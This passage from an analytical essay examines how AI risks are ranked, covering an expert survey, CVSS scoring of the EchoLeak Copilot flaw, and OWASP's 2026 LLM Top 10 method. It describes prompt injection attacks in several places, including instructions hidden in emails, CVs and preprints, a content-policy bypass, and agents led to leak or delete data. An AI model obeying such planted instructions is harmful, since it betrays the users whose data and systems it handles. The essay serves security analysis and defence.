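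The team found its experts through direct invitations, referrals from participants, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. Through the first two routes, which it could track, it invited 826 people, and 163 took part. To qualify, someone needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. About 79% came from Europe or North America, and nine worked for frontier AI companies.

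Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts. They also note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. In forecasting tournaments, estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the survey's because the tournaments used a far higher threshold for a catastrophe, around 800 million deaths in one case.

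Letting experts rate only the subjects they know makes each estimate better informed, but it also means that a different group scored each risk. At the start, 120 people claimed knowledge of dangerous capabilities, 103 of AI security and 34 of environmental harm. If people who study dangerous capabilities are more pessimistic by temperament than people who study security, their risk will rank higher for that reason alone. The team could check this by asking everyone to rate a few of the same risks.

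Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed the study's design, and two of the paper's 188 authors work there. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed, interpreted or reported the data. The panel named finance as one of the three most vulnerable sectors. That finding could help a bank's security team ask for money but could also invite more regulation, so it isn't clear which result the bank would have preferred. The volunteers' shared outlook seems a more likely source of bias than the bank's funding.

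### What counts as a catastrophe?

The label "catastrophic" covers outcomes as different as a loss of $100 billion, the death of a million people, and a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues admit that these may not be equivalent, and that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. So two experts who both wrote down 15% may have been thinking of quite different events.

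The financial threshold for a catastrophic loss is especially uncertain. Testers persuaded the team to raise it from $10 billion to $100 billion, partly because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. The scale now has a gap, because a $50 billion loss falls between severe and catastrophic.

Experts estimated how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years", but the question did not specify whether the harm had to come from one event. At least one expert spread the $100 billion over five years and treated $20 billion a year as the catastrophic level, mentioning that scams in Australia alone already cost about $10 billion a year. The choice makes a large difference for prompt injection, because a million separate thefts of $100,000 each would reach the $100 billion level only if they were counted together.

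Saeri and colleagues say that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Slattery, a co-author, made a similar point in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*: "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen". The project's publicity is less careful. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that 18 of the risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, as though the panel had measured it. *Delphi findings*, also from the Repository, says one chart shows the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", although the experts divided points among levels and didn't have to choose one.

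The paper calls the 10% line a descriptive reference level and warns that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it. But it also argues that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The frameworks it cites come from two US agencies that manage dams. Engineers can base estimates for dams on past failures and physical measurements, whereas the 10% for AI is an average of opinions. The dam standards therefore don't establish the argument for action, though it may still be right, since even a much smaller chance of a million deaths would justify a lot of precaution.

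The study also doesn't show where effort would do the most good, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask which safeguards work or what they cost. An enormous risk can be almost impossible to reduce, while a smaller one has a cheap remedy. The drop in estimated probability between the two scenarios gives a rough hint of how reducible each risk is. For example, the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by about ten percentage points, to 7%. But risks that start high have more room to fall, and the study can't separate that effect from real differences in how easy the risks are to reduce.

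The method is still better than a plain vote for many purposes. Participants can state how uncertain they are and explain their ratings, and anyone can check their numbers in 2030. But its 24 categories cover all of society, which makes them far too broad for a developer who has just found an injection flaw in a mail assistant and needs a score for that flaw.

### How CVSS builds a score

CVSS, the standard severity score for single vulnerabilities, is maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. In version 3.1, the version behind EchoLeak's official scores, an assessor answers eight questions and looks up a number for most of the answers. Four of them concern how easy the attack is. EchoLeak gets the worst answer on each:

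- The attacker can strike from anywhere on the internet (0.85).
- The attack needs no unusual conditions (0.77).
- The attacker needs no account or privileges (0.85).
- No user has to do anything to help (0.85).

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

Three more questions ask how much the attack harms confidentiality, integrity (whether someone can tamper with data) and availability. Each answer is none (0), low (0.22) or high (0.56). The formula combines them so that several harms together count for more than one, but for less than their sum:

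Combined impact = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)

The last question, scope, is whether the damage spreads beyond the part of the system that contains the flaw. If it does, a different formula raises the score. FIRST's designers chose the constants so that scores would agree with experts' judgments of real vulnerabilities. CVSS therefore rests on expert opinion too, though it applies it consistently.

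### EchoLeak's two official scores

The National Vulnerability Database lists only confidentiality as affected, so the combined impact is 0.56. Multiplying by 6.42, the constant for unchanged scope, gives 3.595. Adding the exploitability score of 3.887 gives 7.482, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5.

Microsoft's answers add a low effect on integrity, which makes the combined impact 1 − (0.44 × 0.78), or 0.657. They also bring in the formula for damage that spreads:

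- Impact = 7.52 × (0.657 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.657 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.72
- Score = 1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89) = 9.3, after rounding up

The same formulas show how much each disagreement contributes:

| | Damage stays in the component | Damage spreads |
|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 7.5 (National Vulnerability Database) | 8.6 |
| Slight tampering | 8.2 | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

Scope alone adds 1.1 points and tampering alone adds 0.7. Together they raise EchoLeak from "high" to "critical", which starts at 9.0. Many companies use that label to decide what to fix first.

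Neither answer is clearly wrong. Copilot had permission to read the employee's mail and files, so an analyst can treat these as part of the same system or as separate systems that the attack reached through Copilot. Microsoft knows the product's design better than outside analysts do and had little reason to exaggerate a flaw in it, which gives the higher score some extra weight.

Both assessors agreed that the attack needed no help from a user, but even that is debatable. The employee didn't have to open the email, but nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question. Counting that question as help would lower the scores to 6.5 and 8.2. CVSS version 4.0 handles this better because it has an intermediate option for users who take part unknowingly during normal work. It also replaces the scope question with separate ratings for the vulnerable system and any other systems the attack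 affects.

### Why CVSS suits prompt injection badly

A conventional exploit usually works every time once the attacker has the right conditions, but an injected instruction may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next because the model's output varies. CVSS 3.1 rates the difficulty of an attack only as low or high. Choosing "high" for EchoLeak, while keeping the National Vulnerability Database's other answers, would reduce its score from 7.5 to 5.9.

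Neither answer describes an attack that works occasionally and can be repeated freely. Suppose an injected email succeeds 2% of the time. If an attacker sends it to 100 employees and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The assessor has to decide whether to score the single email or the whole campaign.

The other difficulty is that the damage depends on what the model can reach, which neither a score nor a rank captures well. If a developer connects a model to a payment system, an injection that used to be harmless can move money, even though the underlying weakness is unchanged. CVSS lets organisations adjust a score for their own circumstances, but the published scores that most people see omit those adjustments. Spektion, a security vendor, also criticises traditional scores for rating a flaw in isolation when an agent's risk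 depends on its abilities and access.

The CVSS base score also covers only one part of expected harm: the severity of a successful attack, not its probability. The score stays the same whether attackers are using the flaw every day or the vendor fixed it long ago. EchoLeak still scores 9.3, although almost nobody is vulnerable to it now that Microsoft has fixed it. The vulnerability record therefore also includes an EPSS figure, which estimates the probability of exploitation.

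### What OWASP's scoring system adds

OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), now at version 0.8, to deal with some of these problems. It combines a flaw's base score under CVSS 4.0 with an Agentic AI Risk Score. According to Lakera's *Why we need OWASP's AIVSS*, the second score measures how far an agent's autonomy, memory and interactions with other agents amplify the flaw. Lakera sells AI security and used to sponsor OWASP, so it has an interest in the system's success, but it is right that a flaw rated moderate can do far more damage in software that acts on its own.

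OWASP intends the score to be one input among several when an organisation decides whether to keep using an agent, restrict its features or withdraw it. This is sensible because restricting features is often the most practical defence against injection. The AIVSS documents also describe ten core risks for agents. In an earlier OWASP version, tool misuse was number 1 and "Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation", the entry closest to prompt injection, was number 10. The contents page doesn't present these numbers as ranks, but readers who know the LLM Top 10 could easily read them as ranks.

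EchoLeak's public record contains only the two CVSS 3.1 scores, so an AIVSS assessor would first have to rescore it under version 4.0. The agentic part of the score would probably be modest. Copilot searched an employee's data and followed the attacker's instructions without asking anyone, but the attack didn't depend on long-term memory, other agents or hours of unsupervised work. The OpenClaw attack that MITRE investigated, in which an injected web page ran a script and planted instructions for later, would presumably score much higher there.

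How much a modest agentic score should matter depends on how the formula combines the two parts. The table shows the results of two simple rules if EchoLeak gets 3 out of 10 for agentic risk. It uses the CVSS 3.1 scores for convenience, and the results are illustrations, not official AIVSS scores.

| Illustrative rule | Starting from 7.5 | Starting from 9.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the CVSS and agentic scores | 5.25 | 6.15 |
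| Add 30% of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 | 8.25 | 9.51 |

Averaging would make the theft of a company's files look less serious if the assistant that leaked them had few powers. That seems wrong, because the loss is the same. Adding part of the gap can only raise the score, which fits better with Lakera's description of AIVSS as a measure of how much worse agents make a flaw. But a flaw that already scores 9.3 has little room to rise, so a simple assistant and a powerful agent can end up only a few tenths of a point apart.

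Both rules also preserve some of the disagreement between Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database over EchoLeak. Averaging reduces the 1.8-point difference between their scores to 0.9, and the other rule reduces it to about 1.3. To judge how serious EchoLeak was, an assessor still has to decide whether an assistant and the mailbox it reads are one system or two.

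## Does a low incident count mean that prompt injection is a low risk?

For the 2026 edition of its LLM list, OWASP collected 7,714 records and compared them with the practitioners' vote. Steve Wilson gave ReversingLabs the fullest account of the method. The records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, though Invicti mentions only the vulnerability databases. The project built programs called classifiers to assign each record to a category. Of the records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify, and OWASP set the other 1,075 aside.

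OWASP gave the vote 75% of the weight and the records 25%. The project's leaders said that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data could wrongly override practitioners' judgment. They considered 25% enough to move an entry by "a tier" where the vote and the records differ widely.

OWASP describes the records too loosely as "real-world AI security incidents", since they include flaws that nobody has exploited and probably many harms that had no attacker.

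The count for prompt injection may also be higher than it sounds. If it fell outside the top ten, at least ten other categories had as many records or more. Assuming that the classifiers gave each record one category, prompt injection could have had any number of records up to 603, about an eleventh of the 6,639.

The count must also have used at least eleven categories, although the published list has ten. According to Respan, OWASP folded four risks into existing entries. The classifiers may have counted some of these risks separately. If those included instructions hidden in images or audio, prompt injection's total left out attacks that the published entry covers.

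### What the weights do to the order

The simplest way to combine the vote and the records would be to average the ranks, with the lowest score coming first:

Score = 0.75 × rank in the vote + 0.25 × rank by count

Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh or lower by count, so it would score at least 0.75 + 2.75, or 3.5. The other ranks in this table are assumptions based on reports that sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency ranked similarly in the vote and the count, and that misinformation was near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the count.

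| Category | Rank in the vote | Rank by count | Score | Resulting order of the four | Published rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 (assumed) | 2 (assumed) | 2.0 | 1 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 3 (assumed) | 3 (assumed) | 3.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 11 (best case) | 3.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Misinformation | 9 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) | 7.0 | 4 | 7 |

On these assumptions, sensitive information disclosure would have come first and prompt injection third. Prompt injection could have come first outright only if the category that came second in the vote ranked ninth or lower by count. Sensitive information disclosure can't be that category, because Invicti says the vote and the data "fully agree" on it.

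OWASP therefore probably combined scores instead of ranks. Suppose each category gets a vote score and an incident score between 0 and 1. Prompt injection has a vote score of 1 and, at worst, an incident score of 0, which gives it 0.75 overall. Another category with an incident score of 1 would rank above it if its vote score were above 0.67. Prompt injection stays first if its lead in vote score over each other category is more than a third of that category's lead in incident score.

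A lead that large is quite possible. It would mean that voters considered prompt injection much worse than any other risk, which a rank of 1 can't show. If the lead was small, OWASP must have used some other rule or made an exception.

Published accounts differ on why prompt injection kept first place despite its low incident count. Invicti says the main reason was the "defense effect", meaning that defenders work so hard against injection that few attacks reach a public database. That sounds as if an editor decided the rank. ReversingLabs reports that the balance between vote and data determined every final rank. If so, the defense effect played no part in the ranking, and OWASP offered it afterwards to explain why the vote and the incident count differed. The vote totals would show which account is right.

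### The defence effect and SQL injection

The reasoning behind the defence effect is sound, but limited. A town with good flood walls records few floods, and it would be foolish to stop maintaining the walls. Similarly, someone who takes a low count of prompt injection incidents to mean a low risk might cut the budget for the defences that keep the count low.

Heavily defended flaws can still leave many records. Developers have spent decades defending against SQL injection and have a complete fix for it, yet it came second in MITRE's 2025 ranking of weaknesses. One reason is that defenders create vulnerability records when they test products and publish the flaws they find. Aim Labs, for example, added a record when it found EchoLeak while working on defence. More effort against prompt injection could therefore easily have raised the count in the part of OWASP's corpus that came from vulnerability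 databases.

For OWASP's explanation to hold, it also has to apply more to prompt injection than to other risks. Companies work hard to prevent data leaks too, yet sensitive information disclosure still ranked high in the records. It would be surprising if defences worked better against injection than against leaks, since OWASP's own people say injection is hard to stop.

Invicti credits mature teams with fighting injection relentlessly, but it also describes instructions hidden in images, audio and video as a "mostly undefended" route. If defences were the main reason for the low count, attacks by that route should be common in the records. Something other than defence is keeping that part of the count low. These attacks may be too new, or attackers may not have needed them.

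### From attempts to records

It helps to split the count into the steps that produce it:

The number of recorded prompt injection attacks equals the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed, and then by the shares of those that someone detects, reports and labels "prompt injection". The count can therefore be low even when many attacks succeed, if people detect, report or correctly label only a few of them.

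A low figure at any step produces a low count. The numbers in this table are invented, and each of the four cases ends with ten records.

| Invented case | Attempts | Succeed | Detected | Reported | Labelled as injection | Successful attacks | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 100 | 10 |
| Few attackers | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 100 | 10 |
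| Unnoticed attacks | 1,000,000 | 1% | 2% | 10% | 50% | 10,000 | 10 |
| Wrong labels | 10,000 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 1,000 | 10 |

The top row shows OWASP's explanation, and the row below it shows the sceptic's, that injection is rare because few people attempt it. The last two rows describe worse situations than either, with ten to a hundred times as many successful attacks.

The formula fits incidents better than vulnerabilities. For vulnerabilities, an attempt is a researcher looking for a flaw, so the number of records depends partly on how many researchers look.

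### How often people try, and how often it works

People attempt prompt injection outside laboratories, sometimes for petty reasons. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia found hidden instructions in 17 research preprints by authors at 14 institutions. The instructions told AI reviewers to review the paper positively, much as the job applicant's hidden line told the recruiter's model to approve a CV. Seventeen is a small number, and the newspaper counted only attempts, so nobody knows how many reviews the instructions changed. Cases like these rarely reach a vulnerability database, because they exploit how someone uses a model rather than a fixable flaw in a particular product.

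The evidence on success rates is much better. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition in which people made 1.8 million injection attempts against 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3%, succeeded. But contestants could keep trying, and nearly all the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts.

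Developers' own tests suggest that defences help a good deal. When Anthropic introduced a browser agent in August 2025, it reported that injections succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In November 2025 it reported a success rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with better safeguards. The two tests differed, so the fall from 11% to 1% isn't an exact measure of progress, but it is still the best evidence that defences can stop most attacks that would otherwise succeed.

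Attackers who study a defence do much better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and injections. For most of these defences, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

These results are consistent with each other if defences stop ordinary attempts but fail against patient experts. A low count would then depend on how many such experts are trying, which could change quickly. All these figures are from 2025, and both models and attacks have changed since. Wilson told ReversingLabs in 2026 that attackers' techniques were improving faster than models' ability to detect them, though he gave no figures.

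### Attacks that nobody notices or reports

A successful injection can look like ordinary work, so a lack of detected attacks is weak evidence that none happened. Microsoft said it had no sign that anyone had used EchoLeak, but this is reassuring only to the extent that its logs would have shown such an attack.

Larry Maccherone, who criticized excessive agency's new rank, thinks companies should build fewer guardrails and get better at quickly detecting failures and finding their cause. If they did, the recorded incident count would probably rise as their security improved, so a rising count would be as hard to interpret as a low one.

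Reporting rules will be of limited help. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) describes this requirement as "aimed elsewhere". EchoLeak wouldn't have triggered it, since nobody is known to have exploited the flaw. An agent that misuses permissions its owner gave it may not have a reportable vulnerability.

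### Attacks filed under another name

A diagram in OWASP's document illustrates the labelling problem. According to Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a post on a Taiwanese technology site, the diagram arranges the ten entries in rings. Ways into a system are on the outside, amplifiers that make an attack worse are in the middle, and the final impacts are at the centre. The amplifiers include excessive agency and improper output handling.

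An attack that starts with an injected email can pass through all three rings. The victim notices the leaked files but may never find out about the email. Someone who writes up the case could reasonably call it sensitive information disclosure, and a classifier that uses the write-up would probably give it the same label.

Advisories written by people who know the cause show how much this could matter. Of the 100 advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled by hand, 18 involved prompt injection, making it the third most common category. Thirteen of those 18 also involved excessive agency, improper output handling or both. If a classifier had to choose one category and always chose the consequence over the cause, at most five advisories would count as prompt injection, and it would fall to about seventh.

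In July 2025 someone got a prompt into Amazon's Q Developer extension, a coding assistant. The prompt told the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed it in an official release, but said a syntax error had kept it from running. This was a supply chain attack, because the attacker tampered with software that other people install. It was arguably also prompt injection, because the attacker did this to give a model instructions, so a single label would leave out part of what happened.

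Automated sorting also adds classification errors. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight LLMs with two expert reviewers to test whether models could classify incident reports as consistently as people. The same question applies to OWASP's classifiers. An error rate of 5% would put about 330 of the 6,639 records in the wrong category, which is more than half the maximum possible count for prompt injection.

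Labelling seems to be the most underrated of these explanations. It doesn't assume many hidden attacks or unusually good defences, and it fits the fact that prompt injection ranked third in a hand-labelled sample but outside the top ten in an automated count. It probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since prompt injection would still have made the top ten in that sample. Defences surely stop some attacks too, but OWASP has not shown that they are the main reason for the low count. The low count is weak evidence that prompt injection is a minor risk.

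### Can injection be both unpreventable and well defended?

Ariel Fogel of OWASP called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a conference in June 2026, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026). Wilson considers prompt injection unavoidable. Two months after Fogel's talk, OWASP credited defenders with keeping the incident count down.

These claims are compatible if "unpreventable" means that some attacks will always get through. Jason Soroko of Sectigo, a digital certificate company, told ReversingLabs that every mitigation "lowers probability without reaching zero". A filter that stops 99 attempts in 100 reduces the incident count without fixing the underlying flaw. Wilson's claim that attackers are outpacing the models is harder to reconcile. If he is right, success rates should be rising, and better models can't be the reason for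 a low count.

Containing the damage from prompt injections can lower the incident count even if the injections succeed as often as ever. OWASP advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can then do, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and identity software, told ReversingLabs that when permissions limit a fooled agent to a single record, a breach becomes "a log entry". Log entries don't go into public databases, so these breaches would not be counted.

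This explanation removes the contradiction, but it doesn't fit the rest of OWASP's findings. Excessive agency rose to third because, as Michael Bargury of Zenity put it in OWASP's announcement, it is where "expert judgment and the record agree most clearly". Containment is supposed to prevent roughly that problem. If so many companies were limiting their agents that prompt injection fell out of the top ten, there should also be fewer records of agents with too much power.

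Containment can also hardly have suppressed years of incidents if the field is only now making it the main defence. Hayes said the previous edition still left some hope for a model that could resist being fooled, while the 2026 edition is based on the assumption that every model will be fooled. Some companies will have used containment earlier, and limiting permissions is an old practice in security. But those companies would have to be a large share of the ones attackers target for containment to explain the low count.

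When a prompt injection succeeds and containment is missing, the incident record may describe an agent that deleted files it should never have been able to access. A classifier could well label that as excessive agency, so some of the evidence for that category's rise may come from prompt injections.

### Misinformation, the opposite case

The two rankings differ most for misinformation, which ranked low in the vote and high in the records. OWASP's category covers wrong output that looks credible enough for a person or another program to act on. Invicti gives the example of an assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent ticket, so an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

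OWASP's high count of misinformation cases must be due largely to its choice of databases. Shifat and colleagues found no misinformation in their 100 advisories. If OWASP's vulnerability records were similar, nearly all its misinformation cases came from the AI-harm database. Adding that database would also have lowered prompt injection's share of all cases.

The next table shows roughly how large the effect is if misinformation makes up 27% of the harm records and none of the vulnerability records, while prompt injection makes up 18% of the vulnerability records and none of the harm records. The 27% is the share of unreliable output that Huwyler found in 133 incidents.

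| Share of the corpus from the harm database | Misinformation | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 18% |
| 25% | 7% | 14% |
| 50% | 14% | 9% |
| 75% | 20% | 5% |

If the mixture is about 50%, prompt injection's share reaches one-eleventh, or 9%, which is the most a category outside the top ten can have. The mixture of databases could then explain both of the gaps that OWASP found most instructive. The real mixture may be far from 50%. The exercise shows only that the ranking depends heavily on the mixture, which the compilers choose before they count anything.

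The open dataset *genai incidents*, which is unrelated to OWASP's, illustrates how the choice of sources can affect incident counts. Its scripts collect AI-related vulnerabilities from three databases and harms from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and other collections, then merge the results and remove duplicates. Without the OECD's monitor, which contributes about 10,000 pages, the categories that journalists write about would presumably contain fewer entries.

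OWASP's "misinformation" category covers models that get things wrong, but a classifier could easily also include deepfakes and fake news stories that people made on purpose. Harm databases contain many of these, so including them would inflate the count with events that no developer could prevent by checking a model's answers.

The harm records are still useful, since they cover failures that vulnerability databases miss. But misinformation is also easier to notice than injection. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The other side looked for the cases, couldn't find them and told the court, which put the error on the public record. When an employee's assistant quietly sends a file to a stranger, there is no opposing side checking the work, so the leak may go unnoticed.

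OWASP argues that the low incident count for prompt injection understates the risk, but it treats the high count for misinformation as a warning that voters have underestimated the risk. Both could be right. But OWASP's argument should also allow for the possibility that good visibility makes misinformation look like a bigger risk than it is, just as defences and poor visibility can make injection look like a smaller one.

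Mend.io, a software security vendor, goes further in its commentary on the list and says the record shows that the most expensive failures have no attacker. An incident count can't show that, because three wasted hours and the theft of a company's files each count as one incident. Misinformation might still cause greater losses overall if it is common enough, but finding out would require adding up the losses.

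### The data that would decide it

Each explanation predicts something that people could check.

| If the count is low because... | ...then people should find |
|---|---|
| Defences stop most attacks | Many blocked attempts in live systems, and far more successes in tests with the defences switched off |
| Few people attack | Few attempts even in systems that log everything their models read |
| Victims don't notice | Security teams that miss most of the harmless test injections planted in their own systems |
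| Victims don't report | Many more cases in the private files of insurers and incident response firms than in public databases |
| Records carry other labels | Injections under other categories when people read the records by hand |

The labels would be the easiest to check. Two people could read a random sample of 300 of OWASP's 6,639 records and mark each one in which injected text played a part, regardless of how the classifier labelled it. If they marked 15% of the sample, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. OWASP could also publish separate counts for vulnerability and harm records, which would show how much of misinformation's high ranking came from the harm records.

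Measuring how much defences lower the incident count would take data from the companies that run the models. A provider could publish how many injection attempts its filters catch per million documents, though that figure would omit the attempts they miss. It could estimate those by adding harmless injections to the documents and counting how many get through. Comparing companies would also help. If defences explain the low count, companies with weak defences should suffer many more successful injections than similar companies with strong ones, provided both are equally likely to notice them.

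That last condition is the difficult one, because a company with weak defences probably has weak monitoring too, so it could have the most injections and report the fewest. Planted tests can correct for this if both companies run the same ones and record how many their staff notice. If a company notices one in fifty planted injections and finds two real ones, it has probably had about a hundred real injections, assuming that real attacks are no better hidden than the tests.

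## Is prompt injection a risk, a method of attack or a cause of other risks?

In the headline and first sentence of its article on the 2026 list, Infosecurity Magazine calls prompt injection a risk, a threat and a vector (the route an attack takes). Using these terms loosely does no harm in a news story, but it can decide which category comes first in a ranking, because an attack's cause, method and result are different parts of one event, and whoever counts the event has to put it under one of them.

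A category's place also depends on how widely the compiler draws it.

Advait Patel, the security engineer who commented on the fall of improper output handling, told ReversingLabs that the vote and the incident data can disagree because the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the data shows what has caused harm. The two may also describe opposite ends of an attack, since someone who worries about injection is thinking of how attacks start, and an incident report usually begins with what somebody lost.

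### EchoLeak under six schemes

Several things had to go wrong for EchoLeak to work. Copilot followed instructions in a stranger's email. Its answer then included an image address containing the stolen text, and the employee's browser fetched the image automatically. A content security policy, which limits the sites a page may load things from, should have stopped the browser, but the researchers found a way round it. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* describes the attack as a mixture of traditional flaws and prompt injection.

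The official record also describes the flaw by both its result and its method. Its title, as GCVE reproduces it, is "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", while its one-sentence summary calls the flaw "Ai command injection". The weakness label also changed from command injection (CWE-77) to the more general CWE-74 on 20 February 2026, according to a copy of the record's change log.

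| Scheme | Label for EchoLeak | What the event counts as |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM list, filed by cause | LLM01 Prompt injection | Injection |
| OWASP LLM list, filed by result | LLM02 Sensitive information disclosure | Data disclosure |
| OWASP LLM list, filed by the missing safeguard | LLM10 Improper output handling, or arguably LLM03 Excessive agency | Unchecked output or excessive permissions |
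| OWASP agentic list | ASI01 Agent goal hijack | A change in what the agent is trying to do |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0051 Prompt injection (indirect), then a technique for getting data out | Injection and data theft, as separate steps |
| NIST AI 100-2 | NISTAML.015 Indirect prompt injection, under privacy | Injection, sorted by the attacker's goal |
| CWE | CWE-74 Injection | Injection of any kind, including SQL |
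| MIT domain taxonomy | 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | An attack on an AI system |

Microsoft chose the CWE label, and the security vendor Fidelis Security gives EchoLeak as the clearest example of goal hijack. The labels in the other rows come from applying each scheme's definitions to the facts of the case, and some are open to argument. Excessive agency is the weakest fit because Copilot had to read mail and files to do its job, so its permissions weren't obviously excessive, although it didn't need to load images from outside addresses. Someone who classifies the case by the leak might prefer MIT's neighbouring subdomain, 2.1, which covers loss of privacy.

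People who sort press reports will probably label them by the result of the attack, because that is what headlines describe. For example, the headline of The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) describes data exposure. The article itself quotes Microsoft's phrase about command injection, so a more careful reader could choose a different label.

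### Ten invented incidents, counted three ways

A small example with ten invented incidents, labelled using OWASP's LLM list, shows how much the filing rule matters. OWASP has no category named for damaging actions, so they appear under excessive agency in the final-harm column.

| | What happened | First cause | Final harm | Additional label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A hidden line in an email makes an assistant send a contract to a stranger | Prompt injection | Information disclosure | Excessive agency |
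| 2 | A web page makes a browsing agent post a customer's address | Prompt injection | Information disclosure | Excessive agency |
| 3 | A support ticket makes an agent delete customer records | Prompt injection | Excessive agency | – |
| 4 | Text hidden in an image sends an agent into thousands of paid searches | Prompt injection | Unbounded consumption | Excessive agency |
| 5 | A tampered add-on with needless access copies a client list | Supply chain | Information disclosure | Excessive agency |
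| 6 | A tampered software package steals passwords | Supply chain | Information disclosure | – |
| 7 | An agent with needless deletion rights removes the wrong folder | Excessive agency | Excessive agency | – |
| 8 | A document search returns one client's files to another | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Information disclosure | – |
| 9 | A chatbot invents a refund policy | Misinformation | Misinformation | – |
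| 10 | An agent pays an invoice that its model made up | Misinformation | Excessive agency | – |

Each way of counting puts a different category on top.

| Category | By first cause | By final harm | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | **4** | 0 | 4 |
| Information disclosure | 0 | **5** | 5 |
| Excessive agency | 1 | 3 | **7** |
| Supply chain | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Misinformation | 2 | 1 | 2 |
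| Unbounded consumption | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Prompt injection ranks first in the first count, is absent from the second and ranks third in the last. A strict count by result would give it zero whichever incidents were chosen, even if it had started all ten, because an injected instruction does no harm until the model leaks or deletes data, spends money or gives false information.

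Allowing several labels per incident favours risks in the middle of the causal chain, although it seems fairer. Excessive agency, or too much power, makes both attacks and accidents worse, so incidents of both kinds receive that label. Dividing each incident equally among its labels would stop an incident with three labels from counting three times, but excessive agency would still rank first with 3.3, and prompt injection would tie with misinformation at 1.5.

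The count by cause is probably more useful for a developer deciding what to test for, and the count by harm is more useful for someone adding up losses. Either total becomes unreliable when a compiler combines records that different people filed under different rules, as is more or less the case in a public database.

### Where OWASP draws the boundaries

Respan summarises OWASP's rules for telling neighbouring entries apart. Checking what goes into the model belongs to prompt injection, unsafe use of its output belongs to improper output handling, and incorrect output belongs to misinformation. Excessive agency covers giving a system more power than it needs, which makes damaging actions possible "regardless of what caused the model to misbehave". Vector and embedding weaknesses are separate from injection because an attacker can exploit the way a system searches its documents without planting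 instructions in them.

These are good rules for sorting flaws. A team that finds its application inserting model output straight into a web page can look up the right entry and fix the problem without knowing whether an attacker or an honest mistake produced the output.

They work much less well for sorting events. In EchoLeak, Copilot accepted instructions from an email, which is prompt injection, and the application then let an unsafe image address through, which is improper output handling. Both labels are correct, and fixing either flaw might have stopped the theft. A count that allows one label per event needs a rule for choosing between them, such as "use the earliest flaw" or "use the flaw that was easiest to fix", and these two rules could easily give different rankings.

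### Should prompt injection have its own entry?

The usual argument for listing prompt injection separately is that it has its own cause, the lack of a boundary between instructions and data, and its own remedies, such as filtering incoming text and keeping strangers' documents away from the model. These remedies would not help with an agent that deletes the wrong folder without any injected instruction. For Copilot, Microsoft offered tags that block the processing of external email, though SOC Prime warns that such controls may make the assistant less useful.

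OWASP's main advice on prompt injection is to limit what a model can do when an injection succeeds. This is also the best remedy for excessive agency, which OWASP lists as a separate entry, so it is fair to ask why the list separates the two.

The recruiter's system from the beginning is a good counterexample. A model that scores CVs needs to read them and produce a score, so it has no unnecessary permissions to remove. A hidden line in a CV can still get an unqualified candidate an interview. Classified by its result, this could be called misinformation, since the score is wrong and a recruiter acts on it. But a common remedy for misinformation is to check the model's answer against the source, and that check is unreliable here because the source is the CV containing the attacker's instruction.

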